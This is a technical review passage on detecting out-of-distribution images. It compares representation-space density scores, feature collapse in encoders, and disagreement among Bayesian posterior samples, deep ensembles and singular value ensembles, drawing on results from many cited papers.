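A trained network, or encoder, turns an image into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers called features, and similar objects tend to get similar features. Representation-space detection scores these features instead of the pixels. It can succeed where pixel likelihoods fail, but the choice of encoder often matters more than the choice of score. An encoder may also discard whatever makes an image unfamiliar.

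Papers often describe representation-space detection as detection "in latent space", a phrase that also covers latent-point detection. But representation-space detection computes the code from a real input x, as z = f(x), and requires no decoder.

Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, describe a simple case. They trained a VAE on a miniature self-driving car's camera images in low and medium light, discarded the decoder, and used the encoder to flag bright scenes. The score is the KL divergence of the encoder's Gaussian from the prior. For a coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

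½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a score of 2.3. However, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give 1.8, so an image with an ordinary but precise code also gets a high score. The detector therefore compares an image's score with those of ordinary images, using only the coordinates that respond most to brightness. Its AUROC was 0.852.

### Likelihoods on pretrained features

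Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that likelihood-based detection fails because the likelihood is computed on pixels. Pixel likelihoods depend mostly on low-level properties such as colour and texture. A diffusion model they trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gave higher likelihoods to house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images, as Glow does. When they trained one on a classifier's features of the CIFAR-10 images instead, the CIFAR-10 images generally had the higher likelihood.

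A diffusion model learns to remove noise, here from feature vectors. It also defines a smooth path from any vector z to a vector of pure noise, which gives a likelihood:

log p(z) = log p(noise vector at the end of the path) + total volume change along the path

This is the formula for a normalising flow, with the volume term accumulated gradually.

Their main test used as training data ImageNet-1K, which contains photographs in a thousand classes. The outliers came from four other collections, including surface textures and photographs of plants and animals. The table gives the average AUROCs of three scores that need no labels, for six of the nine encoders. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to nearby training features. The residual score measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which training features mostly vary.

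| Encoder | How it learned | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | with labels | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| DINOv2 | without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| Swin | with labels | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| DINO | without labels | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| ResNet50d | with labels | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| MAE | without labels | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

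Likelihood is clearly the best of the three scores only with ViT. It is level with nearest neighbours with DINOv2, and is behind with the other seven encoders. Changing the encoder can shift the AUROC by about 0.3, compared with less than 0.07 for changing the score. A version of the diffusion model that also uses the classifier's predicted label reached 0.9635 with ViT, against 0.9623 for ViM, the best competing method. So likelihood on features can match the leading detectors, but only with a suitable encoder.

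The right encoder also depends on the outliers. Ding and colleagues tried to detect tumours by training the diffusion model on tumour-free tissue only. The AUROC was 0.894 with Uni, an encoder trained on microscope slides, and 0.613 with DINO, one trained on everyday photographs.

Working with features is much faster than working with pixels. Ding and colleagues' diffusion model trained in about 12 minutes and scored 1,500 feature vectors per second. Bomatter and colleagues' pixel model needed about six minutes per 1,000 images, which is about 500 times slower, though the hardware differed and Ding and colleagues' figure excludes the time taken to run the encoder.

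### Is density optimal if outliers are uniform?

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) give a theoretical argument for scoring inputs by their density. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for separating two known distributions is the ratio of their densities, p_O(x)/p_I(x), where p_O is the density of the outliers and p_I is the density of the in-distribution data. If the outliers are uniformly distributed, p_O is constant, so ranking inputs by low p_I is the same as ranking them by this ratio, and no other score can have a higher AUROC.

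Outliers can be uniform in one space and not in another. Suppose ordinary waiting times have density e^(−x), in minutes, and outliers are uniform between 0 and 10 minutes. A wait of 5 minutes is then far better evidence of an outlier than a wait of 0.01 minutes, because the ratio of outlier density to ordinary density is about 147 times as high. Density in minutes ranks the two correctly. The density of log x is x e^(−x), which is 0.034 at 5 minutes and 0.010 at 0.01 minutes, so the short wait looks more unusual on that scale. The ranking changes because the outliers are not uniform in log x.

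Järve and colleagues acknowledge that density depends on the space, and they hypothesise that some transformation always makes the outliers uniform. In one dimension, the outliers' cumulative distribution function does this. The in-distribution density in the new coordinate is then p_I(x)/p_O(x), the inverse of the ideal ratio. Finding the right space therefore requires knowing how the outliers are distributed. Choosing an encoder amounts to guessing that distribution, much like choosing a reference model for a likelihood ratio.

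The guess is poor for pixels because uniformly random pixels look like television static, not like house numbers. Pixel likelihood does detect static-like corruption. In Bomatter and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 1.00 for photographs with added Gaussian noise.

Outliers aren't always uniform in feature space either. With MAE features and the plant and animal photographs as outliers, diffusion likelihood had an AUROC of 0.414. If the outliers were uniform, an accurate density estimate could not score below 0.5. The diffusion model might have estimated the density badly, but the nearest-neighbour and residual scores were also below 0.5, which suggests that these outliers lie in the crowded part of the feature space. The likelihood reversal can therefore occur with features too.

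Järve and colleagues' own results are mixed. They used features from ResNet-18 classifiers and tested on OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks that divides outliers into near (similar to the training images) and far. With CIFAR-10 as training data, diffusion likelihood scored 0.873 on near outliers and 0.917 on far ones, compared with 0.906 and 0.930 for nearest neighbours. With 200 classes from ImageNet, it scored 0.522 and 0.638, while a single Gaussian that ignored correlations scored 0.709 and 0.772. A diffusion model should be able to fit the features at least as well as a single Gaussian, so the training probably went wrong or the model was too small.

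Dropping the volume term and keeping only the density of the noise vector usually helped. On near outliers, it raised the AUROC from 0.873 to 0.894 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.522 to 0.591 for ImageNet, but it made little difference for CIFAR-100.

### Testing a flow's code

Bomatter and colleagues also ignore the volume term, but they examine the noise vector in more detail. They use a flow trained on pixels, so their "representation" is a code with as many numbers as the image. They test whether the 3,072 numbers from a single image look like independent draws from a normal distribution.

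One statistic, Anderson–Darling, sorts the coordinates and compares their distribution with the normal curve. The other detects repeating patterns by splitting the code into frequencies, measuring the power at each, and dividing the standard deviation of these powers by their mean. This ratio is about 1 for independent normal draws, and would be 3 if a pattern put equal power into one frequency in ten and none into the rest.

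The method converts each statistic to a percentile among held-out ordinary images and takes the higher percentile as the score. This raises the false-alarm rate. If the two statistics were independent, 9.75% of ordinary images would have at least one above the 95th percentile. A second set of ordinary images is enough to correct for this, so no outliers are needed.

The formal guarantee on false alarms is loose for realistic amounts of data, although Bomatter and colleagues describe the resulting control as strict. With 5,000 calibration images and 95% confidence, their upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 20% when the nominal rate is 5%. The rates measured on CIFAR-10 were still close to the nominal ones.

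For a flow trained on CelebA faces, the test corrected the likelihood reversal on house numbers, raising the AUROC from 0.179 to 0.986. It also raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.728 to 0.910. Across 19 artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, its AUROC averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for likelihood and 0.69 for the typicality test. It was weakest on changes in contrast, at 0.60, and did slightly worse than likelihood on added Gaussian noise.

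A flow is invertible, so the code retains everything in the image. But the test depends on the code's axes. Rotating every code gives another equally valid flow, since a rotated standard normal is still standard normal. The rotation would change both statistics, so an image might pass with one flow and fail with the other. The method works because, in the flows that networks learn, unfamiliar images have detectably different codes, though the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

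### What an encoder can lose

Most encoders aren't invertible. Feature collapse occurs when an encoder gives an unfamiliar input the same features as familiar ones.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on DirtyMNIST, a digit dataset with many ambiguous examples, and fitted a density to the features. The densities of FashionMNIST garments overlapped with those of the digits for two older architectures, LeNet and VGG-16, but not for a ResNet-18 trained to preserve distances.

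One cause is that nothing in a classifier's training preserves features that don't help with its task. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) study training sets in which every image is of the same general kind, such as slides of colon tissue. Knowing that an image is a slide doesn't help to tell one tissue class from another. They prove that a network that keeps only the information needed for the labels will discard everything that identifies the kind of image. A tissue classifier might then have no feature that distinguishes a slide from a photograph of a street.

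The proof assumes perfect compression, which real networks don't achieve, so Yang and colleagues ran tests on 11 datasets. For each, they held out some classes as outliers and also used images of entirely different kinds. These are average AUROCs over ten of the datasets:

| Features and score | Unseen classes | Different kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 0.651 | 0.996 |
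| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 0.761 | 0.911 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, highest label probability | 0.783 | 0.874 |
| Frozen DINOv2 as a filter, then fine-tuned nearest neighbours | 0.758 | 0.992 |

A detector that uses frozen general-purpose features almost always detects a different kind of image but often misses a new class of the same kind. Fine-tuning the features makes it better at detecting new classes but worse at detecting different kinds of images. The combined method first rejects images far from the training data in the frozen features, then applies the fine-tuned detector to the rest.

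The filter needs a clean training set. It wrongly flagged 52.5% of ordinary rock photographs when the threshold was set to catch 95% of other kinds of images. Unusual training examples, such as a marble countertop, had widened the range that the filter accepted.

Yang and colleagues' results show only that fine-tuned features lose some information. When the colon classifier's highest label probability is the score, a threshold that catches 95% of images of other kinds wrongly flags 53.0% of ordinary slides. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features are from each class's average relative to their usual spread, wrongly flags only 12.5% with the same network. That difference would be hard to explain if the features held almost nothing that distinguished the other images, so much of the failure comes from using the highest label probability as the score. Yang and colleagues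 acknowledge that they did not measure the lost information directly.

### Making room for outliers

Training can also arrange the features to leave space for unfamiliar inputs. *Variational- and Metric-Based Deep Latent Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dinari and Freifeld, 2022) is motivated by two problems with fitting a Gaussian to each class's features. The features are often far from Gaussian, and many outliers fall well inside the Gaussians of known classes.

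To fix this, they train a second network that maps the features to a new latent space. One part of its loss pushes each class towards a round Gaussian. Another, called a triplet loss, pulls codes from the same class closer together than codes from different classes, and a third pushes the classes apart. The classes end up far from one another and from the origin, which leaves the area around the origin empty. The final score also includes how well the network reconstructs the input.

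Dinari and Freifeld report state-of-the-art results without training on outliers. But leaving space for outliers doesn't ensure that the network maps them there. Without outliers in training, nothing in the loss prevents it from mapping a handwritten 7 to the trousers cluster.

VAEs may be less prone to collapse than classifiers. The thesis *Towards Robust Deep Learning* reports that VAE encoders map OoD inputs mostly to empty regions, or "holes", among the training codes. However, these holes are hard to find in many dimensions. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (2026) notes that a standard VAE's codes lie around the "equators" of a hypersphere. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction is typically within about two degrees of perpendicular to any fixed one, so ordinary codes spread thinly in all directions and leave no obvious region for anomalies. The paper addresses this by compressing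 the codes towards one chosen direction.

Mukhoti and colleagues take a more general approach, which is to stop the encoder from bringing distant inputs together. They want it to satisfy

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

for all pairs of inputs, where d is distance and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

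To encourage this, they combine residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual layer outputs x + g(x), so it adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Spectral normalisation limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If g changes at most c times as fast as x, with c below 1, the layer keeps every distance at least 1 − c times its original size. With c = 0.5, ten layers could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

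In practice, methods aim for the lower bound but don't guarantee it. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) tests spectral normalisation with a limit of 3, but the argument for the lower bound requires a limit below 1. The constraint also can't hold for every input if the features have fewer dimensions than the image, because a continuous map into a lower-dimensional space must send some different inputs to the same point. It also usually preserves pixel distance, which Ding and colleagues consider a poor guide to content because moving an object slightly can change many pixels.

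### Does disagreement add anything to good features?

Mukhoti and colleagues' method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), needs a single classifier. After training, it fits one Gaussian to the features of each class and sums the Gaussians, weighted by class size, to get a density. A low density indicates an outlier. The table compares the AUROCs of this density with those of ensembles, which have five networks for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet.

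| Training data → outliers | Network | Feature density | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 → Tiny ImageNet | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-O | ResNet-50 | 0.594 | 0.555 | 0.512 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-O | Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 0.518 |
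| ImageNet → ImageNet-O | VGG-16 | 0.517 | 0.566 | 0.519 |

With the residual networks, one feature density does about as well as the ensembles on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet-O. The ImageNet-O comparison is somewhat unfair to predictive entropy, since the dataset's creators selected images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

The result differs for VGG-16, which has neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation. Its feature density is barely better than chance at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, while mutual information still detects some of them. Each ensemble member has its own encoder, so an input that collapses onto different familiar features in different members can produce disagreement, even when no single member's density would identify it as out-of-distribution.

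Disagreement among several output layers on one shared encoder doesn't have this advantage. If the encoder gives the 7 exactly the features of a pair of trousers, the output layers disagree only as much as they would on real trousers. *Function Space Diversity* uses such an ensemble and trains its output layers to differ. It found that spectral normalisation made little difference to detection, and reports that Mukhoti and colleagues' ablations agree. For an ordinary ResNet-18, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.945 without spectral normalisation and 0.941 with it. The residual connections may therefore contribute more to detection than spectral normalisation does. The VGG-16 comparison can't separate the two effects because that network has neither feature.

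Feature density also resembles mutual information in that ambiguous inputs don't mislead it. Mukhoti and colleagues selected images to label from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by low feature density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while selecting by a single network's entropy never gave more than about 50%. Ensemble mutual information also did well, but ensemble predictive entropy did worse than feature density. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) adds feature density to a different kind of classifier and keeps the spectral normalisation.

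These comparisons set one network's density against several networks' label predictions, so they don't show whether disagreement between density models would help when all of them use the same good features. Both Ding and colleagues and Järve and colleagues score images by the likelihood itself, not by how much it varies between models. Training ten of Ding and colleagues' diffusion models would take about two hours, at 12 minutes per model. These could be used to test whether the effective sample size can detect outliers in the crowded parts of feature space, where likelihood alone fails. The effective sample size couldn't recover anything the encoder had discarded.

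### The three kinds of detection compared

The table covers the main methods of each kind. A flow's code falls between the input-space and representation-space columns because it is a representation, but it keeps all the information in the pixels and takes as much compute to train as a pixel model.

| | Input-space | Latent-point | Representation-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector tests | An input x, through its likelihoods or label probabilities | A code z with no input behind it | The features f(x) of a real input |
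| What must be trained | Several classifiers or generative models, or one with sampled weights | Several decoders that share a latent space, or one decoder for LES | An encoder, often already available, and a density or distance on its features |
| What it can miss | Inputs on which the posterior samples agree | Codes that all the decoders turn into the same nonsense | Inputs whose features match familiar ones |
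| Cost of one test | One pass or likelihood estimate per sample, from 5 to 200 in the main experiments | Up to 10,000 probabilities for mutual information, or one decoder's derivatives for LES | One encoder pass and a cheap score |

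## When do posterior samples agree on an input they have never seen?

Detection by disagreement assumes that posterior samples agree near the training data and disagree away from it. Training makes them agree near the data, because parameter settings that fit the data badly get little posterior weight. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayes' rule doesn't ensure that the samples disagree farther away.

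Their thought experiment uses a model class with only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Suppose the true function is g(x) = x, the alternative is h(x) = x + 1, and observations have noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each observation favours g by 0.5 nats on average, so 20 observations between x = 0 and x = 1 typically put the odds for g at about 22,000 to 1. Nearly every posterior sample is then g, so the samples agree as closely at x = 1,000, far from any data, as they do at x = 0.5.

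The curves y = x, y = x² and y = x³ fit the same two points but differ at x = 3, so posterior samples can disagree there when the model class contains all three. If the class contained only straight lines, only y = x would fit both points, and the samples would agree everywhere. How much the samples disagree away from the data therefore depends on which functions the prior allows and how probable it makes them.

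### The prior over functions

A network's prior is usually a distribution over weights, so it is hard to see which functions the prior favours. D'Angelo and Henning therefore start with infinitely wide networks, where exact inference is possible. A network with suitably scaled random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers widen. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel k(x,x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, and the kernel's form depends on the network's activation function.

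With one noise-free training point x₁, the posterior variance at a new input x is

k(x,x) − k(x,x₁)² / k(x₁,x₁)

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the training point reduces it. The label at x₁ doesn't appear, so for a given kernel the disagreement depends only on where the training inputs are.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), where l is a length scale. With this kernel, the variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1l from the training point, 0.63 at l, and 0.9999 at 3l. The variance starts high everywhere and falls only near the data. With many training points, it is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data's density, which makes it suitable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

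Many image networks use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The ReLU kernel lacks these properties, because its prior variance changes with distance from the origin and its covariance doesn't track the distance between inputs. As an extreme example, doubling the input to a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output, whatever the weights are. If the training data fix the output at x₁ exactly, all posterior samples also agree at 2x₁ and at 100x₁.

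D'Angelo and Henning found similar failures in two dimensions. When the training points formed two concentric rings, the ReLU posterior was not reliably uncertain in the centre or in the gap between the rings. Crude approximation doesn't explain this kind of failure, because they also sampled finite-width networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, and the results resembled the infinite-width case even at moderate widths. In a one-dimensional test, two priors that differed only in the scale of the weights both fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainty away from it.

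### Can a better prior fix this?

One option is to choose a prior meant to make posterior samples disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Networks with cosine activations and networks built from radial basis functions have kernels close to the RBF kernel. In two dimensions, their samples disagree in the empty regions around the data, but for the radial basis networks the disagreement fades far from the origin.

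The advantage doesn't carry over to images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to distinguish two MNIST digits, using exact inference on 1,000 training images. They used the posterior standard deviation to detect the other eight digits, or FashionMNIST garments. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five pairs of digits.

| Kernel | Other digits | Garments |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, l = 1 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
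| RBF, l = 5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, l = 10 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine, low weight variance | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Cosine, high weight variance | 0.895 | 0.973 |
| ReLU | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel detects garments slightly better than any of the RBF kernels, although it has no theoretical justification here. The RBF kernel measures distance in pixel space, where some outliers are closer to the training digits than some test digits are. Any length scale short enough to flag those outliers also flags those test digits.

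The ReLU kernel has a high AUROC, but its disagreement can also be low on images that barely resemble digits. D'Angelo and Henning found such images by searching two-dimensional slices of pixel space for the points of lowest uncertainty. They suggest a general test in which inputs are drawn from a detector's most certain regions. These inputs should look like training data if the detector's uncertainty reflects the training distribution. Ordinary benchmarks check only a few chosen kinds of outlier.

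A prior that improves predictions can also make detection worse. On data with a repeating pattern, a periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. However, its posterior variance was low both near the data and far from it, because every function it allows repeats the same cycle. The samples' agreement is correct if the pattern does continue. Building more correct knowledge into the prior leaves fewer possible functions, so the samples disagree less.

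### What do ensembles estimate?

Practical detectors add a second source of error because they use approximate posterior samples. Dropout and SWAG vary the weights around a single trained solution, so their samples tend to share its mistakes. If that solution classifies any dark vertical shape as trousers, small variations of it probably will too. The samples can also vary in ways that don't help detection, as SWAG's poor results in Bayesian VAEs suggest.

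Independently trained ensemble members are more diverse, but nothing in ordinary training makes them reach a solution as often as its posterior probability warrants. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, analyse what ensembles estimate without assuming that they are posterior samples. They first show that with n training examples, for large n,

I(y;θ|x,D) ≈ (1/2n) Σ σ_k² / p_k

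where the sum runs over the classes, p_k is the true probability of class k, and σ_k²/n is approximately the variance of the fitted model's estimate of p_k over different training sets. This has the same form as Toure and Stephens' approximation, with variation between training sets in place of variation between posterior samples.

The formula applies to every test input. If it held for the garment classifier, doubling the training data would halve the disagreement about the handwritten 7 as well as about garments. Detection would then depend on the ratio of the two disagreements, which the theorem does not specify. But the theorem assumes that the model class contains the truth and that enough data would determine the parameters uniquely. Large networks violate the second assumption, since different weights can define the same function. D'Angelo and Henning point out that in flexible models,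 disagreement outside the training distribution may persist even with unlimited data. They question whether "epistemic" is still the right word for this disagreement, because more data from the same source would never reduce it.

The variance over training sets suggests another way to estimate mutual information, called the bootstrap. This method retrains the model many times, each time with new random weights on the training examples, and computes the mutual information among the resulting models. Jain and Bates prove that, under similar assumptions, the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian value approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. They then split the estimate into a part due to the data and a part due to the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

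Suppose two reweighted datasets and two seeds give four models. The models trained on the first dataset assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to a label, and those trained on the second assign 0.5 and 0.1. The total mutual information is 0.184. Averaging over the seeds gives 0.7 for the first dataset and 0.3 for the second. The mutual information of these averages, 0.082, is the part due to the data, and the remaining 0.102 is due to the seeds. A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed and changes only the seed, so it estimates something close to the part due to the seeds. In the experiments, training randomness accounted for most of the total, and Jain and Bates offer this as the reason ensembles work well.

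The proof assumes that each model is the exact best fit to its reweighted data. If there is only one best fit, it can't depend on the seed, so the more the seed matters in practice, the further the networks are from the proof's conditions for connecting the bootstrap to the posterior. The experiments therefore suggest that ensembles capture most of what the bootstrap captures, but they don't show that either matches the Bayesian mutual information.

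An ensemble could also detect outliers better than exact posterior samples would. Researchers often use OoD benchmarks to compare methods of approximate inference, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that this is valid only if the exact posterior is known to do well on the benchmark. Otherwise, a higher AUROC is not evidence that the approximation is better.

### Disagreement can shrink in large networks

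Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that posterior samples disagreed less in larger networks, even though a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks with two hidden layers, varying the width of the layers and the number of training images, and repeated the experiment with dropout. On MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was lowest in large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to peak. They call this region the epistemic uncertainty hole.

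Poor accuracy doesn't explain the hole, since larger networks were relatively more accurate on the same training set. The hole also appears outside fully connected networks. In an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, mutual information on test images should fall as training images are added, but it rose until there were about a thousand and fell only after that.

With CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as outliers, the AUROC of mutual information fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot. Fellaji and Pennerath have no explanation for the second failure. One possible explanation, if these networks behave like the ReLU kernel, is that the kernel's prior variance is lower near the origin, and the low-contrast SVHN images may lie closer to the origin than CIFAR-10 photographs do. Detection worked well for large networks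 trained on a lot of data, which is more common in practice. On MNIST, the average disagreement was always higher for garments than for digits, though in the ensembles the gap narrowed as the networks grew.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a large network already acts as an ensemble of smaller ones. If two separate networks give a label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their mutual information is 0.368 nats. If one large network instead contains both as sub-models and averages them, it predicts 0.5, and so does a second large network built the same way. The two large networks agree, so their mutual information is zero. The predictive entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases, but the formula now classifies all of it as aleatoric.

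When the sub-models disagree less extremely, the loss is gradual. If their probabilities vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their mutual information is about 0.08 nats. If each network averages 16 sub-models, the standard deviation across networks is 0.05 and the mutual information is about 0.005 nats, a sixteenth as much. Kirsch found this kind of collapse in explicit ensembles of ensembles, and evidence of a similar collapse in wider networks, from simple fully connected ones to vision transformers. Splitting large networks into diverse sub-models recovered some of the epistemic uncertainty, as one would expect if internal averaging had hidden it.

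Detection can still work after mutual information collapses. If mutual information falls to a sixteenth of its value for every input, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, though any fixed threshold becomes useless. Detection suffers when the fall is larger for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, or when the remaining mutual information is too small to measure with a few samples.

The results of Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, fit this distinction. They trained networks to outline lung nodules, tumours in the nose and throat, and parts of the retina by labelling every pixel. They paired each of four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with ensembles, dropout, one of two versions of SWAG, or no epistemic model. One of the 20 combinations was impossible, so they trained the other 19 five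 times on each of three datasets. The outliers were artificially degraded scans and, for the retina, photographs from different cameras.

In every setup that modeled epistemic uncertainty, it averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric uncertainty, even on OoD images. The ratio was lower with dropout and the simpler version of SWAG than with ensembles. Ensembles were still clearly the best at detecting the outliers. Christensen and colleagues give the usual explanation, that independent training runs produce more diverse networks.

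They attribute the low ratios to epistemic collapse, but a low ratio alone doesn't prove it. Aleatoric uncertainty should be high in the datasets they chose, because several experts had outlined each image and often disagreed, sometimes about whether a nodule was there at all. They also didn't vary the size of the networks, which they list as future work.

### Ensembles of foundation models

Training several copies of a foundation model, a large network that others adapt to their own tasks, is usually too expensive. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, make the ensemble members share most of their weights. Any weight matrix W can be written as

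W = UΣVᵀ

where V picks out a set of input directions, the diagonal matrix Σ scales each one, and U maps them to output directions. The method keeps the pretrained U and V fixed. Each member trains its own copy of the scaling factors in Σ, called singular values, along with its own bias terms and output layer.

For eight members of BERT-base, a language model, this takes 1% more memory than a single network, compared with 700% more for a full ensemble. It doesn't save much computation at test time, because every member still has to process the input.

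Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 images as outliers. This table compares four-member ensembles from a single run.

| Ensemble | Mean mutual information, CIFAR-100 | Mean mutual information, CIFAR-10 | Ratio | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.110 | 0.354 | 3.2 | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| Singular value | 0.007 | 0.026 | 3.4 | 0.827 | 0.839 |

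The rounded means for the singular value ensemble would give a ratio of 3.7 instead of 3.4. This ensemble's members disagree about a fifteenth as much as those of the full ensemble, yet they detect the outliers about equally well. Detection depends less on the amount of disagreement than on how it differs between the two datasets. The small advantage in the ratio is weak evidence because it comes from one run. Neither ensemble is a strong detector here. With mutual information as the score, a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images also accepts 57.0% of the outliers with the full ensemble and 58.6% with the singular value ensemble.

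Turkoglu and colleagues write that mutual information is the more informative score for OoD detection, but their results support this only for the full ensemble. With singular values, predictive entropy did better. The shared weights would explain this if they hide some of the epistemic uncertainty inside each member's prediction, as internal averaging does according to Kirsch.

The disagreement also depends on a setting that the user chooses, whereas a true posterior would depend only on the data and the prior. Before training, the method multiplies each member's singular values by random factors close to 1. On a dataset of flower photographs, a spread of 0.001 to 0.01 in these factors gave a mutual information of about 0.04. A spread of 0.1 gave 0.106 but lowered the accuracy from about 95% to 76%. With no spread, the members stayed identical and the mutual information was zero.

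For language models, the usual way to save memory is to keep the pretrained weights fixed and train small additions called adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and several methods estimate a posterior over those matrices alone. Turkoglu and colleagues compare them on multiple-choice science questions, using LLaMA-2-7B. They measure calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It was 13.4% for a single model, 9.0% for an ensemble of five adapters, 5.4% for a Laplace approximation over the adapters, 4.3% for a method that adjusts the adapters' uncertainty to each question, 3.8% for the singular value ensemble with 16 members, and 3.6% for a variational posterior. Accuracy was between 84% and 86% in every case.

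These figures come from ordinary test questions, so they don't show whether the adapters would disagree on unfamiliar text. A posterior over adapters also includes no uncertainty about the pretrained weights, so feature collapse in the pretrained model could keep the adapters from disagreeing.

### Uncertain about the label, or outside the training distribution?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is about which label to assign, whereas OoD detection is about where the input came from. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog, because it only had to learn what separates the two animals. They make the same objection to Bayesian methods and ensembles, which still measure uncertainty about a label, and conclude that better posterior samples would not solve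 the problem.

Posterior samples can agree on an OoD input and disagree on an in-distribution one. Suppose that a classifier trained on FashionMNIST receives a pencil drawing of trousers. The drawing is OoD, because the training images are all product photographs. Every posterior sample gives "trousers" a probability of 0.99, so the mutual information is zero, and the label is correct. Now suppose that three of the 60,000 training photographs show a cape, which the retailer lists as a coat, and the classifier receives a new photograph of a cape from the same source. This photograph is in-distribution by definition, but the samples may disagree about it because the training set has so few capes. If half the samples give "coat" a probability of 0.9 and "dress" 0.1, and the other half the reverse, the mutual information is 0.368. The detector therefore misclassifies the drawing as in-distribution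 and the cape as OoD.

A defender can reply that disagreement is useful for decisions, because someone who wants correct labels can use the label for the drawing but would need to check the one for the cape. Jain and Bates similarly value epistemic uncertainty because, when it is high, more data of that kind is likely to improve the model. Labelling more capes would probably help here.

This reply works for the drawing and the cape but not for the aeroplane. If every posterior sample recognises dogs by a long snout, and the aeroplane's nose looks enough like one, all the samples will label it a dog, and someone who needs to know that the input is neither animal will get no warning.

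Li and colleagues show a related failure with a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for pictures of dogs were so similar to those for cats that the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The test used one network, so it doesn't show how much several networks would disagree about the dogs. Disagreement often rises on unfamiliar images, as it did in Mukhoti and colleagues' ensembles. The objection is that this association depends on the data and the outliers, so it isn't guaranteed to hold in a new case.

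Generative models avoid the question about labels, but disagreement among their posterior samples is still an imperfect test for unfamiliar inputs. A photograph of a cape might have a high information gain because few training images constrain that part of the model. An unfamiliar image has no information gain if all the decoders assign it the same low likelihood.

### What no detector can learn from training data alone

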